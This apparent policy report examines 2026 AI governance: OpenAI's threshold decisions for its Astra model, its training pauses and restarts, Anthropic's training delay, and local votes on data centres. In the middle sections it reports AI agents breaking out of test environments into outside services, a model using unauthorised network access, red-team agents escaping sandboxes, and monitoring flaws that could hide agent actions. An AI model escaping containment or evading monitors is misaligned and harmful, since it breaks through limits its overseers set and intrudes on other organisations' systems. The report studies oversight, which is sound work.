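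OpenAI's two reports follow a similar division. The Capabilities Report is mostly about facts, while the decision on the Safeguards Report depends on what it means to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework does not quantify. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has further defences, such as software that detects misuse. But no test can establish whether the remaining risk is worth the help that Astra gives to programmers and defenders.

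OpenAI also expected the stricter safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. How many defenders it is acceptable to interrupt in order to stop one attacker is again a question of values.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm contains another such judgment. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework also counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Those figures closely match California's SB 53, so a legislature had already decided part of this value question for every developer the law covers. The lower figures did not change the decision on Astra, because both documents use the same wording for the top level of cyber capability.

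A third judgment, on which people may reasonably disagree, is whether a rival's recklessness should ever justify weaker protection. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI weaken its own. OpenAI must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than its rival. People could have debated this at any time after OpenAI published the clause, almost 16 months before it had doubts about Astra.

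### When the evidence is ambiguous

The two questions are harder to separate when the evidence is unclear. On 7 August OpenAI did not know whether Astra was Critical, so it had to decide how likely this had to be to justify precautions. Suppose precautions cost *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the model is dangerous. If the probability of danger is *p*, precautions are worth taking when *pL* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/*L*.

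If the loss is twice the cost, the company should act only when the probability exceeds 50%. If the loss is 100 times the cost, it should act when the probability exceeds 1%. Two people who both put the probability at 10% could therefore disagree about whether to restrict the model, because they weigh the possible losses differently. The formula simplifies by assuming that precautions always work and that all losses can be measured on one scale.

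More testing can sometimes remove the ambiguity. OpenAI doubted the perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a test with newer flaws and got a clearer answer without needing a value judgment. But the definition of Critical includes the words "many" and "hardened", and a few successful attacks on a browser and an operating system do not show how many other systems the model could break into. Someone has to decide how far to generalise from those attacks, and a more cautious person will apply the label sooner.

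OpenAI's biology tests show that value judgments can enter much earlier. In one test of whether Astra had reached Critical in biology, the model predicted how mutations would affect a human protein. Evaluators need to decide what score would be worrying before they see the result. OpenAI says this threshold is difficult to set, and it provisionally chose 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40.

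The result was closer in a test on viral shells used to deliver genes. Astra scored 0.528 against a provisional line of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. If OpenAI had drawn the line at 0.5, both models would have crossed it. That would have been a reason to investigate further, but it would not by itself have made either model Critical, since the advisory group considers all the evidence.

Experts can estimate how well a score on such a test predicts real danger, but how large a safety margin to leave depends on whether one would rather risk a false alarm or a missed danger. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. Setting the threshold therefore involves both facts and values, and the work doesn't divide neatly between experts and citizens. A public body could still say in advance how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed danger and leave experts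 to turn that ratio into a score, though it would be hard to check whether they had done so faithfully.

### Would outside review delay protection?

One objection to involving an outside body is that it would slow protective measures. If OpenAI had needed an assembly's approval on 7 August, Astra could have kept running for months in environments the company considered inadequate. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems a month earlier, so even a week's delay might have been dangerous. Giving outsiders the full evidence could also have revealed flaws that software makers had not yet fixed.

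This is a good argument against requiring permission to add safeguards. But a precautionary decision can take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards, as happened inside OpenAI, where the confirmation came 25 days after the restrictions. Outsiders could also review the decision while the restrictions stayed in force. OpenAI would have to wait for their review only before relaxing the restrictions or releasing the model.

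OpenAI would bear part of the burden of waiting. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, and it would also lose revenue from a delayed release. Defenders would wait longer too, though OpenAI could give a selected group early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the review took place after release, OpenAI could still restrict access to Astra, but it could not undo an attack already carried out.

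The company may also release another model before a slow review ends. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported on 27 October, eight weeks after Astra's designation, that OpenAI had released a second Critical model. The new model kept Astra's protections and cost half as much as the model it succeeded. A 130-day review of the August decision would have finished seven weeks after that report, though its findings on acceptable risk would have applied to both models.

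OpenAI has since accepted outside scrutiny that lasts about this long. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so a review of threshold decisions would need a broader scope.

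A review of only precautionary decisions would miss cases in which a company wrongly decides that a model is below a threshold. Such a decision triggers no new restrictions and may attract no attention. Outsiders usually learn of it from a system card on the day of release, as they did with Astra's biology results. A reviewer would also need to see the cases in which a model came close to a threshold and the company decided against further precautions.

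## OpenAI's training pauses and restarts from July to October 2026

Developers rarely announce that they are about to start a large training run. Outsiders usually learn of a run when the company releases the resulting model, which may be months after the run ended. In a 2024 interview described in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that pretraining alone could take months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips. A company presumably plans its use of that many chips well ahead, so the decision window for starting a run is probably long, but outsiders can't measure it.

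Little is public about how companies approve a launch. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Sam Altman wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI now prepares a safety case before any frontier reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. A safety case is a structured argument that a run is safe enough. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic assesses the safety of major algorithmic advances, and how easily it could monitor the resulting models, before using them in training. Neither practice involves giving the public a date.

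In 2026, at least two training runs became public before they began, both because the company had postponed them. On 18 August, OpenAI mentioned a run that it was holding back. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders had never seen the November date. They will also have to rely on Anthropic to tell them when the run begins.

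### The July attack and the first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused inference (running a model to produce output) on its research clusters wherever a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

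The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A model practises tasks during reinforcement learning, so it may be using real tools before anyone knows how it will behave. Pretraining carries less of this risk because the model only learns from stored data.

OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, describing it in the past tense and giving no start or end date. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. The company was also restricting its work with Astra in the same weeks, so some of the delay may have had more to do with that model's hacking ability than with Hugging Face.

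The hold on the largest run ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. By then, outsiders had known for ten days that the run was on hold, but they had neither a start date nor a published test that the run had to pass. Ten days was also too short for even a deliberative poll, which takes about five weeks.

### The incident of 20 September and the second pause

On 20 September an internal research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so the model exploited a misconfigured network service to ask a public chatbot questions, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The model was not authorised to do this for the task, and it never identified the author.

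Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI had expected the software to stop it automatically, and staff were confused about what to do when it didn't.

If this alert counted as critical, staff took about two hours longer than the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced in August. Public debate about that limit would not have revealed that the automatic stop didn't work.

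OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It had disclosed the pause by 25 September, when it reported on the incident. The chatbot may not have been the only reason for the pause. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* places it amid reports that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites.

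On 1 October OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models. It announced this 22 days later, on 23 October, in a post about securing its training environment. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* quotes the post as saying the restart came 11 days after the pause began, so the delay in telling the public was twice as long as the pause.

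| Decision in 2026 | Date of decision | Date the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | July or August | 18 August | Unknown |
| OpenAI starts its largest planned run | 28 August | September | Days or weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September | By 25 September | Up to 5 days |
| OpenAI resumes that training | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

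OpenAI disclosed the September pause much more quickly after it began than it disclosed the restart. Someone who heard of the pause on 25 September had six days to try to influence the restart, but could not have known how long they had. In mid-October, people could still have been discussing the terms for ending the pause without knowing that it was over.

### The terms of the restart

OpenAI now trains its frontier models and runs most evaluations without access to the live internet. It built what Diario TI calls an "offline world" of stored web pages so that models can still learn to search and browse. Agents can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. The company also added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the September incident, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

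The isolation is incomplete because staff need some network connections to run and monitor the experiments. OpenAI intends to keep the ban on live internet access until better safeguards justify lifting it, but it has not specified which improvements would be enough.

Before restarting, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of its own agents try to break out. The researchers gave the agents code and hints, which made the test harder on the defences than an attack by an uninformed model. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses in its own systems and told the makers of the affected software.

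OpenAI concluded that its agents had found no way onto the internet that was both easy to exploit and could be hidden from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones on which the monitors would catch the agent. In September the monitors caught the agent, but the run still went on for hours. Exame notes that OpenAI itself judged the protections sufficient for a restart, and that the company admits future models may find other gaps. OpenAI had earlier acknowledged that it should have reacted sooner to containment failures.

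### Who approved the restart, and what outsiders had checked

Neither Asianet Newsable nor the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), names a person or committee that approved the restart. In November, OpenAI described its general procedure, under which a model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That wording doesn't establish whether either body considered the restart on 1 October.

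It is also unclear whether the company's legal commitments covered the decision. The risk assessments in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework apply to models it has released and to some it uses internally, where a model might get around oversight. Altman has said that the industry's older safety policies were mainly about deploying finished models, and that developing models safely will require new tools.

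The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its systems from 21 July to 11 August, before the September pause. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

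METR and Redwood reviewed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review. OpenAI later told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified these patches when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after the restart. The reports on the restart don't mention any outside group that had checked the September repairs either.

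Outsiders also saw only part of what the reviewers had found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. The summary came out 72 days after the review ended, so even that was unavailable to anyone considering the terms of the restart in September.

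### Pauses and delays at Anthropic

Anthropic also interrupted some of its training that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the sets of tasks and tools with which a model practises, for several weeks. OpenAI's September pause was broader because it stopped all training of the most capable models. Pausing only the risky environments disrupts training less, since a model can continue to practise in the others, but the developer must know in advance which environments are risky. OpenAI's September incident began with a search for the author of a blog post, a task few people would have considered high-risk.

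Unlike the earlier pauses, the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November postponed a run that had not begun. He said no incident or specific concern had prompted it. Anthropic wanted to better protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

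Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches found the disclosure among the risks to investors, where the company wrote that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The filing came at least 67 days before the earliest possible start in January. That was enough time for a deliberative poll with five weeks of preparation, or for a process like Taiwan's, but anyone planning one would have had to notice the risk factor and guess the deadline.

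### A safety case before training

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to a training run. On 29 September, two days before it restarted training, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning built around alignment, containment and monitoring. The guidelines do not cover the internal or external deployment of a finished model.

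A safety case on this pattern might claim that a run is very unlikely to cause serious harm outside the company, and support the claim with three arguments. The first would be that the model seldom attempts forbidden actions, supported by tests of its behaviour and records showing that training did not reward cheating. The second would be that the model could not escape if it tried, supported by attempts to break the sandbox. The third would be that staff would notice an escape and stop the run in time. In September the model attempted a forbidden action, escaped, and kept running for hours after the monitoring software had flagged it, so a safety case written the week before would have been wrong on every point except detection.

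OpenAI's guidelines contain details that such a case could use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several:

- Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which they stop.
- The software that grades a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide what it is thinking.
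- Records of what agents do should go into storage that nobody can alter.
- A live monitoring system should alert someone on call and pause a run automatically before it does harm.

The guidelines are detailed but not binding. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it was listing them among its new processes and saying that such requirements slowed its releases, but OpenAI itself writes each case and judges whether it is good enough.

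OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for rules that would bind other developers. OpenAI's proposal for international technical standards would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Amodei goes further, proposing legislation that would require companies to assess the risks before they begin training a frontier model and would let regulators block the run. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, moved somewhat closer to this position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They argued that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

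### Debating the requirement without delaying a restart

OpenAI invited feedback on the guidelines but restarted training two days later, so the replies could hardly have affected that decision. A typical 130-day process that began on the day of publication would report on 6 February 2027. A deliberative poll that began the same day would report on 3 November 2026, more than a month after the restart.

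But by 18 August, outsiders already knew that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment, that the company had paused training and that it was preparing to resume its largest run. A five-week deliberative poll convened that day could have considered the general question of what a developer should have to show before it resumes training after such an escape. It would have reported on 22 September, two days into the next pause and nine days before the restart. OpenAI wouldn't have had to delay any run for the poll, because its staff needed those days for repairs anyway.

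Such a debate would not require the secret parts of a safety case, such as how an agent got out of a sandbox. Participants could discuss how much risk to other companies' systems is acceptable, whether an outside group must check the repairs before a restart, and how soon the developer must announce that training has resumed. Staff and reviewers would still have to judge whether the defences hold. The phrase "acceptably safe" in Feakins and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of judgment, and OpenAI currently makes both.

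OpenAI has said that some of these choices should not be its own. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that whether to let AI improve itself without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Altman and Brockman say that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer", but they do not describe a process for answering it.

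The debate itself need not delay a restart, but carrying out its conclusions might. Suppose the public had asked for outside verification of all repairs, and this had taken three weeks, as METR and Redwood's review did. If the reviewers could start only after OpenAI had finished, the September pause would have lasted about 32 days instead of 11. Reviewers already inside the company could shorten the wait by checking each repair as staff completed it. Requiring the company to announce a restart on the day it happens would add no delay.

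### What a longer pause would cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which they do not quantify, and complain that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Altman still wrote in September that pacing would be "well worth this cost".

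Amodei says that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than a year, so a six-week delay is substantial. By that measure, the 11 days that OpenAI lost are minor, and 32 days would have been noticeable but bearable. A 130-day pause would last over four months, about as long as the gap between leading American developers. One developer could hardly accept a delay that long every time something went wrong. If all of them had to wait, none would lose ground to another American company, but their lead over China would shrink.

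The blog Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. The company released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the run it postponed would not yet have given customers anything to use. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the delay made headlines, but the blog concedes that this is weak evidence because index funds had to buy the shares that day. A rise would also not mean that the delay was harmless, since investors may have expected worse.

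Others object that the companies are doing too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi calls even the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate", and thinks that by racing to build superintelligence the company encourages others to race too. He thinks a few weeks' delay would matter little unless safeguards were much better by the end of it.

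The harm from restarting too early is also harder for a developer to see, because much of it happens outside the company. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Those organisations would have gained from a longer pause if it had prevented further intrusions, and would have lost little if the model had arrived later. They had no part in OpenAI's decision and no way of knowing about it until 23 October.

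## Data centre commitments and the local votes of November 2026

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, but the data centres that training depends on take more than a year to build, and the leases and tax deals behind them can last 15 or 25 years. A data centre is a building or campus of computers and their power and cooling equipment. AI companies use data centres to train models and to run them for customers. A company that wants more computing capacity in 2028 has to secure sites well before then. In some forecasts, computing capacity is the main limit on AI progress.

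Developers usually need a local council's permission to build a data centre, so residents hear about it long before it runs any models, though sometimes not long before the council decides. According to an alert for developers in the National Law Review, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 900 people with a data centre already under construction.

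### Harwood, from confidential talks to a 15-year lease

A developer first needs land near a large supply of electricity, because new transmission lines take years to build. Wisconsin Watch (2026) describes a company scouting the town of Cassville for a centre that would need 400 to 500 megawatts. The town's appeal was a high-voltage line that had entered service in September 2024. A developer must also get the land rezoned, obtain building permits, arrange a grid connection, find a tenant and raise money. Some of these steps can overlap.

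Applied Digital, a Texas company, planned a $3 billion, 280-megawatt data centre in Harwood. The mayors of Harwood and neighbouring Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with the company in July 2025 (Rogelberg 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). The project became public on 18 August (Dubensky 2025, *Data Center Proposed for Harwood Prompts Anger*). More than 100 people came to the first public meeting a week later, and the developer hoped to break ground in September (McDonald 2025, *Proposed Harwood data center presentation draws opposition*).

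| Date | Step | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mayors sign nondisclosure agreements | 18 to 48 days before |
| 18 August 2025 | Project becomes public | – |
| 25 August 2025 | First public meeting | 7 days |
| 2 September 2025 | Council approves a building permit and a first reading of the rezoning | 15 days |
| 10 September 2025 | Council gives final approval | 23 days |
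| September 2025 | Construction begins | About 3 weeks |
| October 2025 | Applied Digital announces a 15-year lease worth about $5 billion | About 2 months |
| By March 2026 | Applied Digital secures $2.15 billion of financing | About 7 months |
| 2027 | Expected full capacity | At least 16 months |

The dates of the council's votes come from Dubensky's *Data Center Moves Forward in Eastern North Dakota* (2025) and *Harwood Signs Off on Data Center* (2025), and the lease and financing figures come from the website Freedom Bunker. Approval came 23 days after the announcement, while construction will take at least 15 months. Residents had asked for more time. Some wanted an environmental impact study, and one warned that people were "too anxious to jump on the AI bandwagon", according to Route Fifty's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025).

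On 1 December 2026, commissioners in Callaway County, Missouri, approved a 25-year tax arrangement for a data centre planned by Crusoe, as KBIA reported in *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026). Ohio has more than 200 data centre projects planned or under construction, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), which also cites a business foundation's figure of $40 billion for investment made or expected there through 2030.

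### Speed or secrecy in Harwood

The public window for the council's approval was 23 days. The mayor had known about the project since July, so the decision window was at least 41 days if he signed on July 31 and 71 if he signed on July 1.

A deliberative poll with five weeks of preparation would have fitted into the decision window but not the public window, so secrecy was the obstacle to it. Secrecy was also the obstacle to a 46-day process like Taiwan's if the mayor signed the agreement by 26 July. A typical 130-day process would have had to start by 3 May, about two months before the earliest date he could have signed, so speed was probably the obstacle unless the town's leaders had heard about the project well before the agreement.

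The mayor, Blake Hankey, says the town had to move quickly. He told Business Insider, as retold in Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, that if he had not signed, the centre would almost certainly be in Fargo and Harwood would collect no tax from it. Fargo was still trying to bring the site within its limits when Harwood gave final approval. But a deliberative poll convened on the day of the announcement would have reported on 22 September, only 12 days after the council's vote. A 130-day process would have reported on 26 December, 107 days after the vote. That would have pushed the start of construction into a North Dakota winter, though the delay is only about 2% of the length of the lease.

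Nick Phillips, an Applied Digital executive, told Fortune that the company's projects "may seem fast to get going" but involve many conversations with the community, beyond what the law requires. In Harwood, the company held its first public meeting only eight days before the council's first vote.

Some residents then tried to set rules for the next project. Michael Swartz, a software developer, and his neighbours formed a group called Voices of Harwood, and by January 2026 they had drafted an amendment to the town's charter. The amendment would have required an independent professional review of the technical information, more disclosure, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city approved a large project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The group needed 40 signatures and gathered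 91 in three days, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. On 3 November, voters rejected the amendment by 325 to 105.

The amendment was a standing rule, and about ten months passed between the draft and the vote. The town could have held a citizens' jury or a typical 130-day deliberative process on it, with months to spare.

### What voters decided elsewhere

The figure of 41 measures comes from Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. Redbud Consulting counted 45, and the Ohio Capital Journal counted 47, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. The counts probably differ partly because the sources disagree on what counts as one measure. WVXU lists results from 18 communities in Ohio. One of them, Wilmington, held four referendums, one for each parcel of land, which brings the state's total to 21. Adding the votes on whether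 to recall three commissioners in Piqua and the mayor of Urbana brings it to 25.

Some totals also changed as results came in. Two days after the vote, ABC Color's *Los estadounidenses respaldaron limitar los centros de datos en las elecciones* (2026) reported that 38 of the 41 had gone against data centres and three were undecided. The figure of 47 in McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026) covers a longer period. It includes every measure from January to 13 November, 46 of which limited development.

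The rules themselves varied widely, as these results from Ohio show.

| Place | Rule or decision | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbard | Ban on all data centres | 76% |
| Sunbury | Ban on centres larger than 25 megawatts | 79% |
| Grove City | Citywide vote on any development of 50 acres or more, or with high power or water use | 54.6% |
| Perry | Developers seeking tax incentives must post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue | 87% |
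| Sprigg | Zoning review for "higher-impact development" | 53% |
| Wilmington | Reversal of four rezonings | At least 79% |

The most common approach, particularly in the Midwest, was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. This allows ordinary data centres but blocks very large ones, known as hyperscale centres. Harwood's would draw about 11 times the limit. The National Law Review notes that critics question whether such thresholds have a clear technical basis and say they are hard to measure.

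Voters made some of these rules difficult to change. In Kansas, they approved a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Edgewater, Florida, also requires a public vote to repeal its ban. These requirements protect a rule from a council that wants to please a developer, but they make the rule harder to correct if the voters were mistaken about the facts.

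Three places in Maine chose six-month moratoria, which stop new approvals while officials write regulations. Six months is about seven weeks longer than a typical 130-day process. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on another 180-day pause on 8 December.

The council of Denton, Texas, adopted a shorter pause of 90 days on 1 December, without a public vote. That is long enough for a ten-week citizens' jury but not for a typical process, unless the council uses its option to extend the pause by another 90 days. Cross Timbers Gazette's *Denton unanimously votes to pause new data center developments* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal in May, about seven months before the pause was adopted, which was followed by a staff report, two required hearings and two readings.

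### How long petitions and campaigns took

Bringing a question to a vote can take longer than a deliberative process. In Wilmington, the council rezoned the land in February 2026. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, opponents filed 1,529 signatures on 20 March, more than the 1,122 they needed. The vote took place 228 days later. A 130-day deliberative process that began when they filed would have produced its findings on 28 July, giving voters 14 weeks to consider them.

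Many petitions fail before any vote. Opponents of a rezoning in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. On 3 March, residents of Independence, also in Missouri, filed a petition against tax incentives for a data centre. The city replied two days later that its charter did not allow a referendum on the matter, and a judge agreed on 25 March.

In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against the city's data centre ordinance because they thought it was too weak. The council repealed it instead of holding a vote. The mayor explained that the council could pass another ordinance at its next meeting, whereas waiting for a vote would have suspended the rules for five months.

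Statewide petitions need far more signatures than local ones. Campaigners in Ohio wanted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. The attorney general cleared their proposal for signature gathering on 26 March, and they had until 1 July to collect 413,487 valid signatures. On 22 June they announced that they would aim for the 2027 ballot instead, according to Ballotpedia News.

### The December votes in Arkansas and North Dakota

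Clarksville, Arkansas, voted on 1 December on how to finance a $6.6 billion data centre owned by Serverfarm. The city council had approved two sets of bonds in July, one of up to $50 billion and one of up to $5 billion, along with agreements for payments in place of taxes. Opponents gathered 425 signatures to force a vote on each. *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026) reports that voters approved the bonds when the centre was already under construction. McCauley points out that this was not a direct vote on whether to build it.

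Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on 15 December on a ban on data centres that use 25 megawatts or more. The measure is a response to a project by Stark Power, which has not begun construction and still needs the city's approval. According to the reporter Achterling, Mandan's officials had been reviewing their own data centre ordinance since at least August.

| Place | Stage of the project at the vote | What the vote could change |
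|---|---|---|
| Harwood | Under construction for over a year | Rules for later projects |
| Clarksville | Under construction | Bonds and tax agreements |
| Wilmington | Proposed, with the council's rezoning complete | The rezoning |
| Mandan | Proposed, with no city approval | Whether the city can allow a centre of that size |

Voters in both Harwood and Clarksville sided with the developer after construction had begun. Residents may be more willing to accept a data centre once they expect to live beside it anyway and want the tax revenue. But two towns are weak evidence, and voters in Piqua banned large centres a year after their commissioners had approved one for Meta.

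### Voting without deliberation

The town of Harwood worded the ballot question, and Swartz complained that it had described his amendment so unfavourably that "even I would've voted no." The regional chamber of commerce circulated a claim that the measure would cost taxpayers between $300,000 and $544,000. An independent panel could have examined that estimate and reported on it before the vote.

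Some voters investigated for themselves. Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center* describes Mark Kerkvliet, a resident for 40 years, who checked with the local electricity cooperative that the centre would not raise bills. But a cooperative that sells power to a data centre stands to gain from the sale. In Missouri, the head of Callaway Electric Cooperative argued that Crusoe's centre would make future rate increases smaller. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* cites a Cornell University study which found that data centres had raised wholesale power prices, with lower-income rural households bearing much of the burden. Both claims could be true, because a centre might spread one supplier's fixed costs over more sales while raising prices across the wider grid. Residents would need time with independent experts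 to work out which effect matters more to them.

It is hard to know how far deliberation would have changed the results. The largest fall in support in Taiwan's assembly was 27.5 percentage points. A fall that large would still have left a majority for the data centre ban in Granville, Ohio, which won 82% of the vote. In Grove City, where 54.6% supported the new rule, a fall of five points would have defeated it.

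Fort Worth, Texas, held no ballot but came closer to deliberation. A city commission led by Michael Slattery, who directs an institute for environmental studies at Texas Christian University, spent months examining how data centres affect power, water and neighbourhoods. It drew on about 1,500 surveys from residents and made 19 recommendations, including water-conserving cooling systems and limits on noise. The commissioners had time to study the evidence, as residents on a citizens' jury would, but residents who only filled in a survey did not.

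### Electricity bills, land and opinions of AI

The votes concern data centres and are not a public verdict on AI. WVXU reporter Isabel Nissley found that Ohioans were worried about electricity costs, noise, pollution, water and officials' lack of transparency. Fortune (2026) describes similar worries in Nebraska, where conservative farmers and environmentalists united over farmland and water. A 25-megawatt cap also applies whether the computers train a frontier model or store photographs.

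Opinions of AI probably influenced the results too. MeteoWeb's *Data center, l'America vota contro i colossi tecnologici* (2026) reports that 57% of voters expected AI to do more harm than good. In a CBS News exit poll, people who held this view tended to oppose a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. This correlation does not show that fear of AI caused the opposition, since people angry about a local project may come to dislike the technology behind it. And Kerkvliet said he opposed Harwood's amendment for the good of the town, not because he liked AI.

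The local reasons are legitimate, because residents have to live with the noise and pay the bills. But nobody asked these voters which models a company should train or what safeguards it should use, so a town's rejection of a data centre doesn't show that it has a view on either question.

### Vested rights

Timing matters more because of vested rights, the legal principle that a developer with a valid approval can usually finish a project even if the rules later change. Many states also require the developer to have spent money relying on the approval. The details depend on the state and the particular approval.

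Nissley expects Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned. Many of the measures only added zoning requirements or future votes, and two in Illinois only expressed opposition. Mother Jones therefore overstated their effect when it reported that voters in every place except Harwood had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

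A referendum on a project's approval can affect a project that a later ban would not cover. Wilmington's voters reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres next to a proposed campus. In Ashville, 82% opposed the village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX. Opponents in Wilmington had to start collecting signatures within weeks of the council's decision, so residents who learn of a project late can lose this option too.

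Later expansions may also remain open to new rules. Harwood's amendment would not have affected the centre already under construction, but according to MeteoWeb it would have covered changes and expansions to existing sites. Applied Digital could expand the 160-acre development to as much as 900 acres. One councilman feared that if the amendment passed, the company might try to detach its land from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue.

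Developers can also challenge new rules in court. Holzman reports in *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers* that the developers of a data centre in Pulaski County, Arkansas, sued the county's governing body over new permit and energy requirements. Holzman also reports that Emporia, Kansas, was waiting for a court to rule on whether the vote for its ten-year moratorium was legal.

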